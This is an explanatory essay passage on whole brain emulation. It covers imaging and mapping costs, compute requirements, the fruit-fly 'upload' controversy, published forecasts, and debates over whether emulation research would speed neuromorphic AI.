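Mapping a brain at this resolution destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest branches of a neuron are about 50 nanometres wide or less, so each pixel has to cover about 10 nanometres. Cutting a whole brain into slices 30 nanometres thick would produce more than five million of them.

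Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way, so estimates for humans start from a projection for mice. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain (about 1.2 million cubic millimetres compared with 500), so at the same rate it would take about 240,000 microscope-years.

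An online memo from 2026 assumes four years instead of five, which gives 80 microscope-years for the mouse and about 190,000 for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. These figures agree fairly well, but they probably all come from the same 2023 work.

The memo calls for some caution because its writer produced it with an AI model's help, its appendices are mostly machine-written, and it describes the mouse scan as if it had already happened. Its figures for faster microscopes, learning experiments and running costs are useful as rough calculations, but they deserve less trust than the published report that much of the memo draws on.

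Storing the images would be a large project in itself. A human brain contains about 1.2×10²¹ cubes 10 nanometres on a side. At two bytes each, that is 2.4 zettabytes, or 2.4 billion terabytes. The best compression so far reduces such data by a factor of up to 128, which would leave about 19 million terabytes. A list of the brain's connections would take less than 3,000 terabytes, at 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses. Researchers could save space by tracing neurons as the images arrived and then deleting the images, but they could not go back to check for anything they had missed.

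### Swelling the tissue

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, but they can't distinguish details less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many of the structures that matter are ten or twenty times smaller. Expansion microscopy solves this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers fill it with a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that the gel swells and pulls the tissue's molecules apart. After a twentyfold expansion, two points that began 15 nanometres apart are 300 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them.

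Twentyfold expansion in every direction increases the volume 8,000-fold, so a whole human brain would become nearly ten cubic metres of gel. In practice a project would first cut it into pieces, perhaps 1.2 million blocks a millimetre on each side. Each would swell to about two centimetres. (One of the memo's appendices has the blocks swelling to 16 centimetres, which is roughly ten times too large.)

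Expansion also makes it easier to see what the tissue is made of. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. Expanded tissue can take up fluorescent labels that attach to particular proteins, such as the receptors that detect a chemical signal. Existing methods can show about 20 proteins.

By the memo's figures, the best demonstration at nearly the required resolution took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope running all year would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres, so a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The estimates for electron microscopes are lower, but each of those instruments costs more.

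Most of that time comes from slow optics. Some existing microscopes light up a thin sheet of tissue and photograph the whole sheet at once. They collect image points 56 times as fast, but their resolution is not yet fine enough. Combining their speed with the best tissue preparation would cut the requirement to about 16,000 microscope-years. At roughly $200,000 each, enough microscopes to finish in one year would cost about $3.2 billion.

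That covers only one pass through the brain. If each pass can image five proteins, imaging twenty would take four passes and 64,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that separate teams have demonstrated the resolution and the speed, but nobody has tried expansion at anything close to the scale of a human brain. Uneven swelling can distort the tissue, and researchers don't yet know how to get consistent results across a huge number of batches.

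### Tracing the neurons

Software next has to follow each neuron from image to image. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Expert reviewers working on a cubic millimetre of human brain tissue spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

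This is probably an overestimate, because about 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are very small. Automatic tracing is also improving. Schons reports that a recent Google tool cuts human proofreading about eightyfold, but that would still leave nearly two million years of work.

Another approach makes neurons easier to tell apart before anyone traces them. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron a random combination of proteins as a barcode, which coloured antibodies make visible. In principle, 20 proteins, each present or absent, give about a million combinations. That is far fewer than the number of neurons in a brain, but software mainly needs to distinguish a neuron from others nearby. The barcodes are genetic, so emulating a human this way would presumably require altering the person's neurons before death.

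### From a wiring map to a working model

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly show how strongly one affects another. Electron microscope images also provide little information about which chemical a synapse uses, which receptors detect it, or which ion channels (pores that let electric current through a cell's surface) a neuron has. Two neurons with the same shape could therefore respond quite differently to the same input.

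Some signals travel outside the brain's wiring. Hundreds of small proteins called neuropeptides drift between cells and change how neurons respond, sometimes for a long time. Hormones from the rest of the body also affect the brain. Researchers don't know how much of this signaling an emulation has to include.

Modellers represent these properties as numbers in equations. The simplest common model of a neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets some of the total leak away, and fires when what remains passes a threshold. A more realistic model divides the cell into compartments and calculates the currents through the ion channels in each one. Schons estimates that modelling even a simple neuron takes between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers. At the upper end, a model of a human brain would need 860 trillion, hundreds of times as many as the leading AI models of late 2025 had.

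A model can match a recording even if these numbers are wrong, because different values can produce nearly the same activity. It might fit all the available data and still behave wrongly in a new situation. Experimenters can rule out many of the wrong values by switching chosen neurons on or off and watching how the others respond. In animals they do this with light, after altering the neurons genetically, but nobody can do it cell by cell in a living human brain.

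Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories and personality, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains. Sandberg and Bostrom had also distinguished a generic emulation, which would have the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an emulation of an individual, which would keep most of that person's memories and skills. To test the difference, they suggested training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation responded as the animal had learned to.

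The em lawyer in Hanson's forecast could practise at once only if the emulation kept a real lawyer's knowledge. A generic emulation would have to study law first, which would require its synapses to change.

### Synapses that change

Brains learn partly by changing their synapses. Some changes last less than a second, others develop over minutes or hours, and over days or weeks neurons form new connections and lose old ones. A scan shows the result of these processes at one moment but not the rules that govern them.

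An emulation with fixed synapses might still behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, because the activity already passing through its network could let it understand and answer a sentence. But it could not form lasting memories or learn a skill, and its behaviour might become less human as it missed more of the synaptic changes that a living brain would undergo. A language model's connections also stay fixed while it answers questions, but the earlier conversation remains available as input. The emulation would need some substitute for that, and would still lack much of what makes up a person.

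Schons says that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring, among other components, and that no existing model has all of them. Zanichelli and colleagues list the chemical signals that adjust neurons among the important mechanisms that models mostly omit.

The rules by which synapses change are hard to discover because the best microscopes destroy what they examine. Researchers would like to see a synapse in full molecular detail, expose it to a known pattern of signals, and look again an hour later, but they can see it in that detail only once. If they instead compare similar neurons preserved at different times, differences between the neurons obscure the change.

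One possible solution is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them in many different ways, and examine each one at a chosen moment. According to the memo's machine-written appendix, each measurement would cost $30 to $100. On that basis, a million measurements would cost roughly $100 million including equipment, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they would in a brain. Each batch of neurons also needs one to three months to mature, and more money would not shorten that time.

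Drugs give some evidence of how exact the rules must be. A person who has taken a strong dose of a benzodiazepine, a sedative, may hold a conversation and later remember none of it. So a chemical change can disrupt learning while leaving most moment-to-moment behaviour intact. An emulation might therefore get by with level 4 or 5 for quick responses but need the chemistry of level 6 or 7 to learn properly.

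That need not take all the computing power of level 6, because much of the chemistry behind learning is slow. If a model updated its chemical concentrations once a second instead of 10,000 times, the requirement would fall from 10²⁵ to a still very large 10²¹ FLOP/s. The rules are also probably similar in most people, so researchers might need to find them only once, though each person's wiring would need its own scan.

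Nobody knows how long it will take to discover the rules of synaptic change, and this is the greatest uncertainty in emulating a human brain. Scanning the brain is mainly a matter of building enough equipment, and one can at least estimate the cost.

### Giving the brain a body

An emulated brain would need a body to control and an environment to sense. Sandberg and Bostrom thought simulating these would be one of the easier parts. They scaled up from a simulation of the muscles in an arm and estimated that a whole body would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A convincing environment for all the senses would take several times as much. Together, the body and environment would take less than a thousandth of the computing power needed for even a level 4 brain emulation.

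The first emulation could run in a much simpler environment, with just enough sights, sounds and other sensations for the brain to act and for researchers to test it. A human mind kept there for long would probably find it confining.

The signals between brain and body may be harder to simulate than the surroundings. Standing up involves constant exchanges among muscles, joints and nerves, and the model would also need hormones and signals such as hunger. A new emulation might need practice to control an unfamiliar body, which is another reason it must be able to learn.

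### The computer

A fairly detailed model of a human brain would need 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to the memo's calculation from data published with the 2025 report. Almost all of this computation is for synapses. The model updates each of 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, at about eight operations per update. The neurons add only about 2%. Schons gives a similar round figure of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the whole model.

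This model calculates voltages and ion channels, so it belongs at level 5, where the 2008 estimate was 10²². The estimates differ mostly because the 2025 model divides each neuron into five compartments, while the 2008 model used about 10,000. If the fine branches of neurons turn out to do important calculations of their own, the requirement could be much higher.

At 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the model would need about 209,000 H100 chips. Many neurons in the human cortex fire only a few times a second or less, so most synapses receive no signal at most time steps. By the memo's estimate, updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would reduce the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50.

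Memory doesn't shrink in the same way, because the computer has to store every synapse, active or not. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes). An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them takes 34,000 chips. Adding the information needed for learning roughly doubles the total, and storing some of the numbers less precisely brings it back down to about 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips. The memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips also assumes that the model can do without roughly the weakest half of the synapses. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still work without them.

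Schons also estimates that emulating a human brain would take 20,000 chips, but he assumes the simplest kind of neuron, so his figure doesn't confirm the memo's. According to both sources, and to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and communication are tighter limits than arithmetic. In the largest simulation they describe, 86 billion simplified neurons ran on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than a biological brain. The chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

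Communication also limits how fast an emulation could think. The detailed model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to finish one step before they start the next. The memo estimates that 20,000 chips would take about 11 millionths of a second per step to calculate the neurons, but at ten times human speed only 10 millionths would be available. Five times human speed might be possible on this hardware. The ems in Hanson's scenario who think a thousand times faster than people would need a very different kind of computer, because at that speed each step would end before a message could cross the network.

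### What an hour of thought would cost

Running 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour, so an emulation that worked at human speed would cost 200 times as much. At five times human speed, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, or 40 times as much. If the emulation needed all its synapses, it would require 44,000 chips, and its costs would more than double.

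Emulation compares even less favourably with engineered AI. The memo assumes that one running copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, so the same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. An emulation that took four hours to write a 2,000-word document at human speed would cost $160,000. The AI could write the same document, about 3,000 tokens, for less than ten cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. Even if it produced a hundred times as much text while working out what to write, the cost would be under $10.

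This comparison is fair only for work that the AI can do as well as the person. It might be worth paying $40,000 an hour for a task that no AI could do, or when one particular person's judgement is needed.

The price would also fall. A 200-fold reduction would bring an emulation to the cost of the professional, and Hanson expected early savings larger than that. Cheaper chips would help, but they would make engineered AI cheaper by the same proportion. To compete with AI on price, emulations would need savings that engineered AI doesn't share, such as a much simpler model of the synapse that still learns as a real one does.

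## How far brain emulation has got, and when it is expected

Nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps of worms and flies, recordings of most of the neurons in a young fish's brain, and a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. But there is not yet any one animal for which they have a complete map, a complete recording and a model that has passed tests against both.

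### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Researchers published the connectome of the millimetre-long roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 and have since mapped nine more worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models combining the wiring with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours, but that none reproduces the worm's behaviour in general.

Critics of emulation often ask why anyone should expect to copy the human brain's 86 billion neurons if nobody can copy the 302 in the worm C. elegans. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. The best recordings capture about half its neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, and less than a third when it moves freely. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current software can track.

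This explains why the worm, despite its small size, has lagged behind larger animals. It also implies that the wiring alone was not enough, and nobody expects to get the missing recordings from a human brain. The worm may still be the best animal for finding out how much a wiring map can reveal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to run light-controlled experiments across its whole nervous system until researchers know what every neuron does with its inputs.

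### One fish, recorded and then mapped

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can record activity across most of the brain. Over five years and hundreds of attempts, researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. No two brains have quite the same wiring, so using one animal rules out differences between fish as the reason a model fails to match the recordings.

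In March 2025 the team released the recordings as a test called ZAPBench, in which a model receives part of the recording and has to predict what the neurons do next. A high score would not make the model an emulation, because a general-purpose statistical model might predict the activity without reproducing what causes it. Testing whether models predict better when they are also given the wiring will be more informative, but this requires the finished map, which the team expected in 2026. In September, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the researchers behind the latest fly map still listed the larval zebrafish among the brains they aimed to map next.

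No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

### What the fly's wiring predicted

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, led from Princeton, published a complete connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers had corrected the tracing software's mistakes.

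Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the map into a working model. *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, explains how little they added to the wiring. They used the simplest common model of a neuron, the leaky one described earlier, and gave every neuron the same threshold and other electrical properties, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses between the two neurons. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the sending neuron uses, which another program estimated from the microscope images.

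To study feeding, the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through the network. After a few steps it reached MN9, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. The team also used the model to identify neurons along the way, including some that should trigger the same movement without sugar. They then activated those neurons in living flies with light. They could check 164 predictions about feeding and antennal grooming, and 91% were correct, or 84% excluding the predictions they tested with light.

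This is probably the best evidence so far that wiring can reveal what neurons do, since the predictions could easily have failed and nobody had tuned the neurons one by one. But it covers only two simple behaviours, and the model can't learn, fly or court a mate. Schons adds that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

Another 2024 model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They kept the measured wiring fixed and trained the unknown properties of the neurons until the network could detect motion. The model agreed with recordings from about 25 independent studies, which they had not used in training. Researchers who know what a circuit does can therefore infer some of what a wiring map leaves out by training a model to do the same task. It is hard to see how they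 would do this for the parts of a human brain that plan or reason, because nobody can specify the task precisely enough.

FlyWire's map covers only the brain. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of one fly's brain together with its nerve cord, which functions like a spinal cord. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that each leg's circuits mostly control that leg on their own and coordinate with the other legs' circuits. In September a second team published the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons. Google Research, one of the partners, calls it the largest brain map to date in *A connectomics milestone*. Researchers can now compare the male's wiring with the female's and look for the neurons behind differences in courtship and fighting.

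Within days, people had connected the male fly's wiring to video games and a robot. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The one that played the music game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of visual input.

### Did Eon Systems upload a fly?

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand, cleans itself and eats a slice of banana. The next day the company's chief executive made a much larger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling the fly a real uploaded animal with "91% behavior accuracy". He also thanked Hanson and Sandberg, among others, as advisers.

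The technical details came two days later. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a combination of published parts: Shiu's brain model, the visual model, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. (Shiu now works for Eon.) The company's own contribution was to connect them in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, and activates the matching sensory neurons.
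2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "forward" or "turn left".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

The wiring therefore chose between behaviours, and other software carried them out.

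| In the video | What the wiring contributed | What engineers added |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Signals to go forward or turn | All the leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Grooming | A signal to groom when dust activates touch neurons | The grooming movements |
| Feeding | A path from taste neurons to MN9 | The link from MN9 to the movement of the proboscis |
| Seeing | The structure of the visual model | Training to detect motion; the activity had little effect on behaviour |

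Engineers also set by hand how strongly each event should excite the sensory neurons and how far a given signal should turn the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and Eon used a handful of them. Eon's model had no nerve cord, although the June map suggests that the cord controls most of walking.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that supports brain emulation, adds that the body's controllers can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step. It argues that an emulation should be tested by comparing activity inside the model with activity inside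 a living fly, for instance in the circuit that serves as the fly's compass.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington connected a simulated fly body to the 302-neuron wiring of a worm. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's wiring.

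The sphinx shows that realistic walking is not evidence of a realistic brain. But its connections were arbitrary, whereas Eon read signals from neurons that earlier experiments had linked to steering, grooming or feeding. Eon's wiring probably did determine when the fly groomed and ate. Shiu's model had already shown this without a body, so the video adds little evidence about the brain.

A useful check would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the same body still behaves like a fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests a control of this kind in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the same article, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says that Eon has not published enough detail to show whether its model is more accurate than a random network. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur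 ?* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Alexander Bates, a lead author on the June map, who had expected a detailed account to accompany such a large claim. By mid-October, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper about the virtual fly, according to Троицкий вариант.

The 91% figure is the share of correct predictions in Shiu's earlier study of feeding and grooming, so it doesn't measure the virtual fly's behaviour either. Shiu told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

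According to Preserving Hope, Andregg later defended the word "upload" by telling the news site The Verge that there are different levels of it. Preserving Hope replies that by this definition, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before Eon did anything. The critics seem right about the word. An upload is supposed to carry over a particular animal, including what it has learned, and nobody tested that. Andregg acknowledged that this fly can't form long-term memories.

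### The mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly, and nobody has a complete map of its brain. The largest detailed simulation of a mouse brain covers only the cortex. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and a group of Japanese researchers ran it on the Fugaku supercomputer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. They gave the neurons realistic shapes and electrical properties based on laboratory data, but had to estimate which neurons connect to which from samples of tissue and maps of the links between regions. They showed that an existing computer can run a detailed model of this size, but without the real wiring they could not tell whether it works as a particular mouse's cortex does.

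The MICrONS project recorded activity and mapped wiring in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, though Schons says its proofreading is unfinished. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a larger programme, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

Recording brain activity is further behind. The best optical methods can record about a million neurons, or 1.4% of a mouse's brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data neuroscientists can record per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008.

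### A simulation with 86 billion neurons

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai produced the human-sized, 14,000-chip simulation mentioned earlier. It ran at about 1/120 of real-time speed, so five minutes of brain activity took around ten hours to simulate.

They based its wiring on an MRI scan of one of their own brains. MRI can't show individual neurons or synapses, so they had to guess at the connections between cells. They gave each neuron an average of only 600 synapses. Schons says the real number is five to ten times higher, though the total of 170 trillion synapses used above implies it is only about three times higher.

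The Fudan simulation is useful evidence about the limits of computers but much weaker evidence about brains. Its builders had no wiring map to copy, and nobody can check its individual neurons against a living person's. The fly model is much closer to being an emulation, even though the Fudan simulation is as large as a human brain.

### What a connectome costs

Schons estimates that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million in total. Recent projects in flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, so proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for about a billion dollars, the full cost would have to fall to around $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

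The historical trend is too slow for that. The price fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. At that rate it would take another 70 years to get from $100 to one cent, and human neurons already cost more than $100. Anyone who expects a human connectome before the 2090s must assume that costs will fall much faster.

The projected cost of mapping a mouse connectome has fallen sharply since 2023. That year, the Wellcome Trust's report estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion, and that the work could take 17 years. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google tracing tool that cuts proofreading about eightyfold. That would reduce the cost by a factor of at least 70, but both figures are projections, and nobody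 has mapped a mouse brain at either price.

PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost of mapping a mouse brain down to $100 million. Cutting Wellcome's proofreading bill to one-eightieth would still leave roughly $90–260 million, before any imaging. Schons also says that the tool can proofread 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If a person has to work alongside it throughout, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, and $100 million would cover wages of only $13 an hour, with nothing left for microscopes. The $100 million figure therefore depends on barcodes or better software removing most of the remaining human work. Later in the essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, which seems more realistic.

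### How one model arrives at 2064

The most explicit forecast of human brain emulation comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. (Some later papers credit its date to the 2008 roadmap that he wrote with Bostrom.) A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results are spread. In each run Sandberg drew:

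- **The level of detail needed**, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons. This sets how much computing power the emulation takes.
- **The budget for computing**, between $1 million and $1 billion.
- **The future price of computing**, from a curve fitted to past prices that eventually levels off.
- **The year serious research begins**, at some point in the following 30 years.
- **The time scanning takes after that**, about ten years, give or take ten.
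- **The time it takes to learn how to turn a scan into a working model**, with a much wider spread of 30 years.

The first three give the year when a project could afford a powerful enough computer. Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements is ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Across 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and 2.4% before 2040.

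These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became good enough. If those are included, half of all runs succeed only by the early 2070s. With an older set of computer prices, 51% of runs failed, but the median date among the successful runs was earlier, at 2059, because those pessimistic prices turned many late successes into failures.

Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of Sandberg's successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Hardware's share now looks too high. By the estimates given earlier, about 44,000 H100 chips could hold a fairly detailed model of a human brain. At roughly $25,000 each, they would cost $1.1 billion, close to the top of Sandberg's budget. If that level of detail is enough, hardware is nearly ready, and the date depends mainly on the neuroscience. Sandberg considered the neuroscience the hardest part to estimate, and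 warned that his results mostly combine his own guesses.

Which requirement comes last also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, working emulations of smaller animals should appear years before a human one is affordable. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after a long period of little apparent progress. Computers might by then be so cheap that a million dollars would pay for many emulations at once. In some runs the number was in the billions, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take such cases.

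### Newer dates

Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, the mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to as late as the 2090s.

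His budget for emulating a human brain also seems low by his own figures. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about a hundred billion dollars at current prices for microscopes and storage, which is more than he allows for the whole emulation. His late-2040s date therefore depends on mapping getting considerably cheaper.

Neuroscientists in general expect a much longer wait. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them for a paper published in 2025. The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that an emulation could, even in theory, be created from the structure of a preserved brain.

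| Forecast | Worm | Fly or larval fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Median 2064, if it ever arrives |
| Neuroscientists, 2025 | 2045 | Not covered | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | No date | 2029 to 2034 | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

Schons has spent far longer on the question than most survey respondents, but he also leads work in the field and hopes to attract funding. The neuroscientists know how hard the experiments are, though few of them have reason to follow the price of mapping a neuron. Schons's dates also assume that the project gets its funding and succeeds at each earlier stage, while the survey respondents said when they expected emulation to happen.

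Much of the uncertainty about when brain emulation will arrive comes from funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. In a field that small, one large, well-run project could bring the dates forward by years, but they could slip by decades if nobody funds one.

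## Whether progress on one route would speed the other

Brain research might give AI developers ideas they could use long before anyone has a working emulation, and AI that could do neuroscience might bring emulation forward by decades. Forecasters usually date brain emulation and engineered AI separately, but if either effect is large, the date for one depends on progress on the other, and money spent on one route may help a different one arrive first.

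### Would brain research produce another kind of AI first?

To emulate a brain, researchers have to learn how its parts work. AI developers could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI without scanning a brain.

*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon 2011) reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to human-level AI. Their answer concerned what would happen if emulation came first. Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit considered whether people should try to make emulation come first, which also depends on what else emulation research would produce.

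The best-known figure from the 2011 workshop is an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before brain emulation. It doesn't cover the chance that either would arrive before engineered AI. Later accounts tend to quote the figure without mentioning whether it was conditional on extra funding for emulation research, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to provide that funding.

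*What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes two more of its results. If engineered AI came first, the participants gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win", meaning more or less that things go well for humanity. Their best guess, decided by a tiebreaker, was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, because this would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner. One reader asked whether the same argument counts against accelerating engineered AI, and someone from the institute that published the report agreed that it does.

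As a rough calculation from these numbers, suppose extra funding ensured that some brain-based system arrived before engineered AI, with an 85% chance that it was neuromorphic and a 15% chance that it was an emulation. If neuromorphic AI offered a 10% chance of a win, emulation would have to offer about 37% for the plan to match the 14% from engineered AI. If neuromorphic AI offered only 5%, emulation would have to offer 65%. The report notes many shortcomings in how it collected the estimates, so these results are not worth much as forecasts. But they do show that someone can consider emulation by far the safest route and still have good reason not to fund it.

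A commenter in the same discussion disputed that neuromorphic AI would come first, arguing that knowing how neurons work is about as far from knowing how to build a mind as knowing how transistors work is from knowing how to program a mind. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, that brains show one way of connecting them, and that researchers could simulate the simpler parts of a brain before the whole.

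The two brain-based routes may also be hard to separate. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* described a continuum between copying a brain in detail and inferring useful principles from it, since better understanding would reduce the computing that an emulation needs. Early emulations would be far too expensive to compete with human workers, so anyone who wanted to sell emulations' labour would have to find out which details of the brain they could leave out. A designer of neuromorphic AI would want much the same knowledge.

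### Eth's case for better probes

Eth compared what each route requires. Engineered AI needs AI research and computing hardware. Neuromorphic AI needs hardware and a conceptual understanding of the brain. Emulation needs more hardware, less conceptual understanding and far more detail about the brain. Eth doubts that anyone can get this detail without nanoscale probes, which don't yet exist, to record what happens inside synapses in a living brain.

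Eth would expect safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a brain. Safety falls at first, because a brain-like system is messier and its makers would find it harder to give it the values they choose. It rises sharply only when the system is close to a full copy of a person's brain, because the person's values are copied too. Neuromorphic AI is at the bottom of the curve. He therefore favours speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first.

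He thinks probes would pass that test where neuroscience in general might not, because emulation needs them more. Probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to engineered AI, but he expects the two brain-based routes to finish close together and engineered AI to finish well before or after both. Suppose engineered AI is due first, neuromorphic AI ten years later, and emulation two years after that. If probes brought neuromorphic AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation would overtake neuromorphic AI, but engineered AI would still come first.

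In that example the probes don't change which route comes first overall, and the example looks a lot like the situation in 2026. Eth's argument is stronger if engineered AI stalls. It also depends on whether he is right that emulation needs probes. Zanichelli and colleagues propose an approach that starts with small animals and would not need probes.

### Why partial success might do harm

Some people conclude that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. Some parts of a brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so a project would have good models of single neurons, patches of cortex or the rules of learning years before it could emulate a whole person. AI developers far outnumber emulation researchers and are practised at turning such models into products. Human values probably depend on many parts of the brain working properly together, so they would be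 among the last things a project got right.

The clearest example is the rules by which synapses change, which an emulation needs in order to learn. A project that discovered them would know how brains learn, and an AI company could use that knowledge without copying anyone's brain. At least one company, Flourish, is reportedly already spending on this, with $500 million in funding and the aim of finding the brain's core algorithm.

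A project could try to keep its results secret until the emulation worked, but it would have to keep a large group of specialists quiet for many years, and rivals would still learn something from seeing that the project was continuing. The project could also use machine learning to fill in what it failed to measure. But training rewards a model for performing well, and most ways of performing well differ from how a particular person's brain works. A system patched this way might act like the person for half a minute and then diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect.

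Some who find the argument convincing make a partial exception for brain mapping, because a list of connections doesn't reveal how the brain learns. This seems reasonable, though maps help researchers test theories of learning.

### About a day

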